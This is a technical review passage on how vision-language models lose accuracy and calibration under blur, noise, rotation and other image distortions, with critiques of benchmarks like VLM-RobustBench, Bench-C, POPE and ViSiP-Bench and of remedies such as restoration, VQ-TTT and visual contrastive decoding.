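A fairer comparison would give every distortion the same visible strength. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tried this in a pilot study with 18 distortions. They adjusted each one until the distorted image differed from the original by a set amount on LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images look. Six VLMs, including GPT-5.2, then answered 100 questions that required reading text in images and reasoning about it. The table shows the average share of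 their accuracy on undistorted images that the models lost.

| Distortion | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Elastic distortion | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Darkening | 6% |
| Fog | 4% |

At matched strength, distortions that smear or displace fine detail still do several times as much harm as those that change brightness or add grain. This is better evidence for the general pattern than anything in VLM-RobustBench, but it doesn't support the patch explanation, because these questions depend on reading. Blur can erase the difference between two letters for any reader, whether or not it uses patches. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of their final benchmark because it made characters unrecognizable even at moderate strength.

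They also tested combinations of distortions, which VLM-RobustBench applies one at a time. Pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs lowered accuracy by about the sum of their separate effects or by less. A real photograph may be dark, grainy and blurred at once, so tests of single distortions can underestimate the loss of accuracy.

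### Relations between objects

A vertical flip turns "the cup is above the plate" into a false statement, and a horizontal flip swaps left and right. A VLM that describes the flipped image correctly is then marked wrong, so some of the 10.3 points that models lost to vertical flips may come from correct descriptions. Flips also reverse text in the image or turn it upside down, which makes the text harder to read but doesn't change its meaning.

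The same problem affects rotation in *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which tests questions about relations between objects. The study rotated images by 90 degrees but kept the original answers, on the grounds that people mentally correct for rotation. On MMRel, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.8% for GPT-5.1, from 90.9% to 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 64.0% to 30.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random guessing would score about 50% on balanced yes/no questions, so Claude's 30.5% suggests that rotation often reversed its answers instead of making them random, as would happen if it described the rotated scene as it appeared.

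Much of the loss is reversible. Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the image was rotated hardly helped, but it did help to have a small detector find the rotation and turn the image back. On multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, Reefknot, GPT-5.1 then scored 95.0% on relations such as actions, compared with 95.4% on the original images, and 73.8% on perceptual relations such as position, compared with 74.1%.

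For their tests of noise, Shin and colleagues excluded distortions that change the geometry of the scene, because these can make the correct answers wrong. They chose blur, impulse noise, pixelation and a change in colour saturation, at the second-lowest severity. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 lost between 9 and 12 points on perceptual relations, compared with 3 to 4 points on actions and other interactions. On yes/no questions, it lost less on perceptual relations (about 2 to 3 points) than on the others (3 to 6 points). Damaged information about position cannot fully explain the large losses on multiple-choice questions, because changing the saturation moves no objects and hides none, yet it lowered the score on perceptual relations by 10.4 points, nearly as much as blur did.

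The effects were smaller on the other two sets. The four distortions lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMRel by 2.5 to 4.3 points, and cleaning the images with restoration software recovered about half or more of the loss. Shin and colleagues report much larger drops, of 9 to 12 points, on the third set, R-Bench. But they calculated these drops from the clean score on MMRel, 89.83%, instead of the clean score on R-Bench, 80.15%. Compared with the R-Bench clean score, accuracy fell by 2.1 points under changed saturation and rose by less than a point under the other three distortions. So moderate noise does not consistently damage GPT-5.1's understanding of relations.

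### Locating objects

MMBench's questions about object location lost no more than 4.5 points of accuracy on average in Saxena and colleagues' tests. They were not among the five categories that lost the most, and the fifth of those, relations in nature, lost 4.5 points. Image style and attribute comparison lost the most, at 5.3 points each, and both can depend on texture or colour.

Choosing among described locations is easier than pointing to one. *LongChart VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that draw on several charts, also asked models to mark the evidence for their answers with coordinates or rectangles. The rectangles were often inaccurate, and having to produce them lowered the best models' accuracy on the questions from 85.5% to 57.6%. These images had no added noise, so any fall in pointing accuracy on noisy images would need careful comparison with accuracy on clean ones.

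*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes questions about locations and relations under blur, noise, low light, compression and reduced resolution, each at eight severities. It measures how far into the language model clean image vectors can still replace damaged ones and repair the answer. In a related test on 543 real photographs taken in poor light, five models stopped depending on the image vectors about two and a half layers earlier than a predictor based on clean images had indicated. The difference may come from real low light, which would mean that synthetic darkening does not fully reproduce its effects, or from a change in how the test was done.

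### Compressed and reasoning models

Developers often shrink a VLM to run it on a phone or a robot. One method stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Rounding the weights adds small errors throughout the model, which could make it less tolerant of errors in the image. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, an uncompressed model with about a fifteenth as many parameters. The test used 100 examples that both models had got right on clean images.

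After moderate blur, each model got three of the 100 questions wrong. In a further comparison, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost three points more than the 16-bit version. Erol treats this as extra sensitivity caused by compression, but the difference is only three questions. Three errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the test rules out a collapse in accuracy under moderate blur but is too small to show whether compression makes a model somewhat less robust. VLM-RobustBench shows clearer differences between models, and larger models are not consistently more robust. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-14B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 9.0% of the settings, compared with 3.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

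Reasoning before answering raises accuracy on clean images, but distortions then reduce accuracy by more. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% with clean images, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Its accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points over all 133 settings, compared with about 0.5 for the direct version. The worst distortion lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 9.0. This may be because the reasoning version uses more of the image on these questions, so a distortion can remove more of what it uses. It still did better on distorted images, with an average accuracy of about 46% compared with 35%.

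### Frontier models

The full benchmark of Cheng and colleagues applies glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shifts and snow, at three severities each, to 812 questions. Proprietary models were the most robust. On documents, receipts, signs and similar material, Gemini 3 Flash kept 92% of its clean accuracy in its worst setting, and GPT-5.2 kept 80%. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, they kept 86% and 72%. The average across all 18 systems fell from 83% on the first group to 68% on the second. Colour shifts were among the main causes of this difference, and the answer to a question about a chart can depend on the colour of a thin line.

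A model that is more accurate on clean charts can be less accurate on distorted ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 78.2% of the chart, table and geometry questions correctly on clean images, compared with 71.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But in its worst setting it fell to about 49%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell only to about 62%. *LongChart VQA* finds that leading models handle common image distortions well, and that some distortions raise their scores.

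The newest proprietary models in these corruption tests are Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which *BRUCE* (2026) tested on scientific questions with images. On chemistry questions from ScienceQA, Claude Opus 4.7 degraded the most of any model, scoring 0.348 on the benchmark's degradation index. The much smaller InternVL2.5-8B degraded less. But on another set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% even with clean images. More likely than not, the scoring program failed to recognize the model's answers. *BRUCE* suggests that the questions were too difficult, but random guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right. If the same fault affected some of the model's answers about distorted images, the model would appear more fragile than it is.

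## Degraded images that raise scores

Noise and blur sometimes raise a VLM's score. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the visual-quality paradox in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They degraded benchmark images in five ways and compared each model's accuracy on the degraded and original versions. The table gives some of their results in per cent. MathVista asks mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, and TextVQA tests reading.

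| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MathVista | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MathVista | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.3 | 26.5 | 61.6 | 77.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 29.8 | 57.5 | 65.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 25.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| Defocus blur | 24.4 | 25.7 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Snow | 24.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 64.6 |
| Fog | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.6 | 73.7 |

All five degradations raised LLaVA-1.5's MathVista score, by 1.08 points on average, but on TextVQA every degradation lowered every model's accuracy. Xing and colleagues suggest that degrading an image can help with reasoning because it suppresses irrelevant detail and makes the model focus on relevant detail.

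### Attention entropy and the logit lens

To test this idea, Xing and colleagues measured how LLaVA-1.5 distributes its attention over an image while answering. They divided the attention on each region by the attention it receives when the instruction is just to describe the image, which discounts regions that attract attention whatever the question. If $a_i$ is the resulting share of attention on region $i$, the entropy is

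$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i .$$

The entropy of attention falls from 6.4 when it is spread evenly over 576 regions to 4.6 when spread evenly over 100. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, entropy generally fell as the images got worse.

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not whether it is in the right place. A model whose attention was concentrated on a random speckle would also have low entropy. The evidence that attention is in the right place is a heatmap for a single question. Accuracy also doesn't follow entropy closely. On ScienceQA's image questions, LLaVA-1.5 gained less than a point under noise and blur, and lost about 1.4 points under snow and 1.3 under fog.

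The other evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that treats a vector from the middle of a language model as if it were about to become a word. It multiplies the vector $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ by the matrix $W$ that the model normally applies only after its last layer:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell).$$

Xing and colleagues applied this method to the 50th image vector for a question about a germinating plant. The last layer gave "plants" as the most likely word when the image was noisy, but irrelevant words when it was clean. This example covers only one patch of one picture. LLaVA's training also scores only the words of the answer, so it doesn't require an image vector to predict a sensible word. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly measure visual understanding.

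### A gain of eleven questions

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) released answers for only 1,000 of its 6,141 questions, so the test probably used those. If so, LLaVA-1.5's average gain amounts to about 11 questions. If a degradation changes 10% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about one point, which is as large as the gain. All five degradations raised the score, but this is weaker evidence of a real improvement than it seems, because all five comparisons use the same clean score. If that score was low by chance, every degraded score would look like an improvement.

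LLaVA-1.5 also had little accuracy to lose when images were degraded. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that it scored 23.6% on MathVista with images and 20.3% without, while its language model alone scored 22.0%. The images added about three points, compared with 19 for GPT-4V. According to Lu and colleagues, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 26.3%, more than LLaVA-1.5 reached with any version of the images.

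Models that use images more also lose more accuracy when the images get worse. Under motion blur, Phi-3-Vision's MathVista score fell from 45.2% to 32.5%, and its score on questions about charts and other figures fell from 57.6% to 27.9%. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference across twelve benchmarks, where the strongest blur lowered average accuracy by 22.8 and 28.4 points for two Qwen models but by 12.4 points for a LLaVA model.

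LLaVA-NeXT's gains are harder to explain by the choice of questions. Its 4.2-point gain under fog is about two standard errors even assuming its answers to foggy and clear images are unrelated, and more if most of its answers stayed the same. However, the fog results have a different problem.

### Signs of faults in the scores

Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision each have identical fog and clean scores on MathVista, overall and in all 12 subcategories. Each model's fog and clean scores also match in every category of MMMU, a set of university-level questions. The most likely explanation is that these models received clean images in the fog test.

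Other models may also have received clean images. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.6% with and without fog, and VLM-R1 scored 63.2% with fog and 63.1% without. If the LLaVA models also received clean images, their gains of 1.5 and 4.2 points show how much a score can vary between two runs on the same images. Each model gained less than that under the other degradations.

The scores for images that Xing and colleagues first cleaned with restoration software have a clearer fault. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL and VLM-R1 scored 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions under every degradation, although guessing would get about a quarter right. Qwen2.5-VL's overall ScienceQA score fell to about 38%, as expected if the scoring program marked every image question wrong and scored the text-only questions as usual. On MMMU, LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.0% after one group of restoration programs and 33.1% after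 another, whatever the original degradation. Both scores are higher than its 28.7% on clean images.

None of these faults affects the losses on TextVQA, which are far too large and consistent to be due to chance. The evidence for gains on reasoning tasks is much weaker.

### Confidence behind the same answer

Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's confidence changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their study of 849 unstable questions, proposes a score that accounts for confidence. Their test, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities and records the probability $p_k$ that each of 13 VLMs gives to each of $K$ options.

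The score uses two quantities. One is the uncertainty $S$, the measure from 0 to 1 that rises as the options become more equally likely. The other compares the model's highest probability with the result:

$$C=\begin{cases}1-\max_k p_k & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \max_k p_k & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

$C$ is low when the model is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, and let $[x]_+$ stand for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

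$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+ .$$

The middle term adds a penalty when a model becomes more certain while $C$ gets worse. The last term reduces the credit for an improvement in $C$ when uncertainty also increases. In the following example, the correct answer is A.

| Image | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | $S$ | $C$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.30 | |
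| Blurred | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Noisy | 0.04, 0.88, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.88 | −0.76 |

When an image is blurred, the model still answers correctly but with less confidence, so accuracy doesn't change and RAS is negative. Noise makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

RAS can be negative even when a model's confidence is as trustworthy as before. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 60% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.6. Suppose corruption lowers such a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to match. Its average $C$ rises from 0.18 to 0.48. For a model with the same accuracy that is always completely certain, $C$ rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The increase is 0.30 in both cases, although only the first model's confidence fell with its accuracy. Sui and colleagues point out that $C$ is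 not an estimate of calibration.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Sui and colleagues find that, in some settings, mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the model's probabilities less reliable. On average, though, all 13 models lost accuracy. The researchers explain the effect in those settings by grouping answers according to whether they were right before and after corruption.

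| Clean → corrupted | Share of answers | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

If more answers become right than become wrong, accuracy rises even though the model has become less sure of the answers that stayed right. Only about 0.017 of the overall fall of 0.080 comes from answers that stayed right or stayed wrong, which accuracy doesn't capture. The rest comes from answers that switched between right and wrong.

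Many of the corrections look like luck. About 24% of all answers changed, which implies that 41% of the wrong answers that changed became right. With four options, a model that switched at random from a wrong answer would be right a third of the time.

These figures also suggest how noise could raise a weak model's score without sharpening its focus. On average, corruption made 23.2% of the right answers wrong and 10.0% of the wrong answers right. At those rates, a model with a clean accuracy of 66.7% would lose about 12 points, but one that starts at 23.3%, like LLaVA-1.5 on MathVista, would gain about two, because it has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones that might change. The rates would not apply exactly to MathVista, because 45% of its questions have no answer options, which makes a lucky correction less likely.

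### Which model is most robust?

The ranking of models depends heavily on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on Bench-C's corrupted images (55.2%) and Emu3 the lowest (31.1%), but by RAS, Emu3 ranks second and Qwen2.5-VL last. The last column of the table shows each model's loss as a share of how far its clean accuracy exceeds 25%, the chance level with four options.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | RAS (rank of 13) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (rank) |
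|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 4.9 | −0.049 (1) | 23% (3) |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | 4.1 | −0.057 (2) | 40% (13) |
| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 4.0 | −0.058 (3) | 21% (2) |
| SAIL-VL | 58.0% | 6.3 | −0.073 (6) | 19% (1) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 | −0.118 (13) | 28% (7) |

Emu3 scores well on RAS mainly because its accuracy on clean images was already low. Sui and colleagues do not specify how many options the questions have, but if chance accuracy is above about 18%, as it is with five or fewer options, Emu3 loses a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL does. Sampling error in Emu3's clean accuracy alone makes a loss of anywhere from about 31% to 59% plausible.

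In this comparison, RAS adds little information beyond the change in accuracy. The two differ by no more than 0.02 for each of the 13 models, and their correlation across the models is 0.97. The gap was somewhat larger for GPT-4o, whose probabilities Sui and colleagues estimated by asking it 100 questions repeatedly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 7.6 points from 68.0% on clean images, and its RAS was −0.106.

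The choice of questions complicates all these figures. If one of the three small VLMs behind the selection chose option $k$ in a share $\pi_k$ of the five severities, its instability on that question and corruption is

$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right).$$

A question's instability is zero if all five answers agree, even if the clean answer was right and the model gave the same wrong answer at every severity. The measure favours questions on which answers fluctuate, and models are probably close to guessing on many of those. That would inflate the number of both lucky corrections and losses.

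The selection also favours questions about web pages, maps and charts, so a model that is poor at fine detail may rank lower than it would on a broader test. When Sui and colleagues left out any one of the three small models and repeated the selection, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained, so the selection does not depend entirely on any one of them. None of the three is among the 13 models they tested. Sui and colleagues present Bench-C as a way to diagnose failures, not to estimate how common those failures are.

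### Calibration on degraded images

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence in answers about corrupted images. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as severity rose, while confidence stayed fairly stable and above accuracy throughout. On hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but when given a noisy version of the image, it reported nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence.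 The samples were small, with 36 easy and 29 hard questions, and all three models are now old. Some refusals to answer also reduced the number of confident mistakes.

A model's internal probabilities may be more informative than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two for Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if confidence carries no information. Under strong glare, internal probability scored 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. After a severe loss of resolution, the figures were 0.95 and 0.50. On clean images they were 0.92 and 0.49, but the model made just one error there, so that comparison means little. Erol found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal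 probability was almost constant, at about 0.999, on a common set of questions about photographs, so the measure isn't useful for every model.

Stated confidence and internal probability were both poor guides to accuracy in severe low light. When Ferdous reduced brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing, but stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and internal probability by 0.06. Darkening alone probably would not reduce accuracy this much, since the models Saxena and colleagues tested performed almost as well on images at a tenth of their original brightness. Darkening to 15% before adding noise cuts the image signal's power by a factor of 44, or about 16 dB, so the noise obscures much more of the picture.

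Temperature scaling, a standard correction, made calibration worse in this case because it was tuned on clean images. It divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant $T$. On clean images, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time with a confidence of only about 90%, so its confidence needed to rise. The best $T$ was 0.5, which doubles the log-odds. In severe low light, this turns a confidence of 87% into about 98%, although only 22% of the answers are right. The calibration error there rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

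### Restoring the image first

If degradation hides detail, restoring the image might recover some accuracy. Xing and colleagues tried NAFNet for noise and blur, MWFormer for snow and fog, and several diffusion models, which generate plausible new detail. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on TextVQA, where it scored 77.9% on clean images.

| | Degraded | After NAFNet or MWFormer | After a diffusion model |
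|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 70.3 | 38.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.2 | 53.9 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 73.7 | 73.6 | 51.8 |

NAFNet recovered 54% of the loss from motion blur and 31% of the loss from noise. It cannot add information about the original scene, because of the data-processing inequality, but it can turn smeared strokes back into shapes that resemble the letters the VLM was trained on. It did not help with defocus blur, probably because its deblurring version was trained on scenes with motion, where the blur has a different form. The diffusion models made results much worse, probably because they often replaced letters with plausible but wrong ones.

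On MathVista, restoration lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in every case, for example from 56.5% to 40.0% under defocus blur. Xing and colleagues conclude that restoration suits human taste rather than the model's needs. A simpler explanation is that NAFNet, which was trained on street scenes and phone photographs, may distort the thin lines and small labels of a diagram. LLaVA-1.5 barely used the diagrams, so it had almost no lost accuracy to recover.

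However, the contrast between reading and other tasks is not well established. The faulty ScienceQA and MMMU scores cannot support it, and restoration also helped with tasks other than reading. On the perception part of the MME benchmark, which includes object recognition, NAFNet recovered 89% of the points Qwen2.5-VL had lost to motion blur. In Shin and colleagues' tests, restoration also helped GPT-5.1 with relations between objects. Whether restoration helps seems to depend at least as much on how well the software suits the damage and the type of picture as on the task.

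### Adjusting the image for the model

Xing and colleagues propose a method that lets the model adjust each image to suit itself. Visual-Quality Test-Time Tuning (VQ-TTT) first mixes the image $v$ with a blurred copy $v*K_\sigma$:

$$v'=(1+b)\,v-b\,(v*K_\sigma).$$

A positive $b$ sharpens the image and a negative $b$ blurs it. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its blurred value is 0.6, then $b=0.5$ raises it to 0.9 and $b=-0.5$ lowers it to 0.7. While the model is in use, VQ-TTT tunes $b$, the blur width $\sigma$, and about 100,000 parameters added to the first two layers of the image encoder. These are tuned to minimize the entropy of the model's answer, which makes the model more confident.

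Like Tent, VQ-TTT can reinforce wrong answers, and calibration evidence suggests that models are often confident in their wrong answers about degraded images.

The reported gains are small. VQ-TTT raised LLaVA-1.5's scores by 1.1 points on MathVista, 2.7 on MMMU and 0.5 on TextVQA. LLaVA-NeXT gained 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points on the same benchmarks. The baselines are clean-image scores, so the gains do not show that the method repairs damage from noise or blur. With VQ-TTT, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.4% on MathVista, the same as it scored under motion blur without tuning.

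In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used correct answers instead of confidence as the training signal. They tested Bagel, a model that can both interpret and generate images, on degraded pictures. If it answered a question correctly, they trained it to answer directly. If it failed, they trained it to generate a cleaner version of the picture before answering. A second stage rewarded correct answers and no longer required the generated version to match the original pixel by pixel.

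The method made Bagel much more accurate on degraded images and preserved its performance on clean ones. The generated images also scored higher on visual quality without the pixel-matching requirement. In this model, training for correct answers produced better-looking images, which is evidence against the idea that VLMs and people need different kinds of images.

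## Reliance on language when the image is unclear

A perfect reasoner would also rely more on its expectations as an image became less clear. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a banana, and yellow bananas are nine times as common as black ones. Bayes' rule multiplies these prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the image is if the banana is black than if it is yellow:

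$$\frac{P(\text{black}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{black})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{yellow})}\times\frac{P(\text{black})}{P(\text{yellow})}$$

| Image | Likelihood ratio | Odds of black to yellow | Probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| Noisy | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

With the noisy image, "yellow" is the best answer even if this banana is black. This doesn't require much extra noise. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of a typical likelihood ratio is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise divides the logarithm by four, which reduces a ratio of 30 to about 2.3.

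So relying on the prior is an error only when the model gives it too much weight. If a model counted only half the evidence from the clear image on a logarithmic scale, its likelihood ratio would be $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. It would put the probability of black at 38% and call a plainly black banana yellow. Another error is to answer "yellow" without expressing doubt when there is an 18% chance of black. Gemma 3 came close to this in Sui and colleagues' tests, where its uncertainty hardly rose as its accuracy fell.

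### Subtracting the answer to a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added noise to images in small steps:

$$v_t=\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1}+\sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_t .$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the image's remaining power, and after 22 steps about 10% is left. In Leng and colleagues' main illustration, a photograph of a black banana among other fruit, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". An ideal reasoner's answers would shift the same way, so this doesn't show that the model overweighted its prior. They also found that models given distorted photographs more often hallucinated objects that are common in the training data or that tend to appear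 beside the objects shown.

Their remedy, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), runs the model on both the original image $v$ and a noisy copy $v'$. If $s(y\mid v)$ is the score the model gives to the word $y$ before it converts scores to probabilities, the new score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,s(y\mid v)-\alpha\,s(y\mid v').$$

With $\alpha=1$, the calculation could go like this:

| | Score of "black" | Score of "yellow" | Probability of "black" |
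|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Noisy copy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| VCD | 3.5 | 1.2 | 91% |

Under Bayes' rule, VCD seems to amplify the evidence from the image, although it is meant to counteract the prior. If the noisy copy contains no information, the difference between its two scores is the log of the prior odds. For the original image, the difference is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. With $\alpha=1$, the formula therefore leaves the prior in place and counts the evidence from the image twice. This would exactly correct a model that gives the image half its proper weight, but it would make an ideal reasoner overconfident. For the clear banana, the odds would become $30^2$ to 9, giving black a probability of 99% instead of 77%.

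VCD also discards any word whose probability given the original image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. Otherwise, the subtraction could promote absurd words because they scored even lower on the noisy copy.

On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, VCD raised the accuracy of three VLMs by 0.9 to 5.8 points, depending on the model and the set of questions. On the MME benchmark's questions about existence, number, position and colour, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 565 to 605 and InstructBLIP's from 380 to 448. Position scores fell slightly in two of the three models.

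### Why the gains on POPE are misleading

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that these gains have nothing to do with better grounding. The table shows some of its results for LLaVA-1.5 when the model always gives its most likely answer. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in both sets. The absent objects in the COCO questions are random, while those in the GQA questions would fit the scene.

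| | COCO accuracy | COCO "yes" answers | GQA accuracy | GQA "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy copy alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

Noise made the model answer "no" more often, which is reasonable when it can't detect the object. VCD subtracts the scores the model produces from the noisy image, which pushes its answers towards "yes". This helps on COCO, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and hurts on GQA, where it already answered "yes" too often. A crude rule that answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close scored 89.6% on the COCO questions, higher than VCD.

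The original results for LLaVA-1.5 fit this account. Leng and colleagues report that accuracy on the same kind of GQA questions rose from 75.1% to 76.1% with VCD. But their precision and recall figures imply that the model wrongly identified 37% of the absent objects as present with VCD, compared with 29% without it. InstructBLIP is a counterexample, since its rate fell from 43% to 36% by the same calculation. Yin and colleagues did not test that model.

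Part of the gain also comes from how Leng and colleagues chose answers. They drew each word at random according to its probability, so a model that assigned 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes" would output "yes" about one time in eleven. VCD's constraint removes "yes" here, because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. When Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without the subtraction to three models on GQA, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the full method.

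Outside POPE, when LLaVA-1.5 chose its most likely words, VCD raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 21.6% to 25.4%. These results are good evidence that VCD's gains on POPE do not reflect better grounding in LLaVA-1.5. They don't show that the subtraction is useless when a model does overweight its prior. Testing that requires questions where the prior is known to be wrong.

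### Clear images that contradict expectations

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built ViSiP-Bench, a set of 4,500 four-option questions about rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models whose answers the paper shows replied 114.

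Different models can guess different answers from the question alone, so Ma and colleagues first ask each model every question without the image. They then drop the few it gets right. The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer when given the image.

| Model | Prior adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
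| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 59.4% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1% | 21.5% |

When GPT-5.5 answered incorrectly, it repeated the answer it gave without the image about 87% of the time, compared with the third expected if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Human reviewers checked that each picture clearly supports one answer, so the visual evidence should outweigh any sensible prior. But a picture that is clear to people may not be clear to the language model if the encoder misses the crucial detail. The adherence rate therefore combines errors from overweighted priors with errors from weak vision.

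Larger models resisted their priors better in Ma and colleagues' tests, although the paper concludes that size doesn't help. Adherence to priors fell from 51.5% in the smallest InternVL3.5 model to 30.0% in the largest, and from 63.2% to 37.0% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. The only exception to this trend among the six open families is that InternVL3's two largest models scored almost the same.

They also measure how far the image changes the model's probability for the correct answer $a^*$. With $p_B$ for the probability without the image and $p_V$ for the probability with it, visual information gain is

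$$\mathrm{VIG}=\ln\frac{p_V(a^*)}{1-p_V(a^*)}-\ln\frac{p_B(a^*)}{1-p_B(a^*)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model in effect assigns to the image. The median for Qwen3-VL-8B was 10.8, so on half the questions the image multiplied the odds of the correct answer by 50,000 or more. Yet the model kept its original wrong answer on 43% of the questions. It seems to use some images decisively and others hardly at all. Ma and colleagues report that larger models are especially prone to this split.

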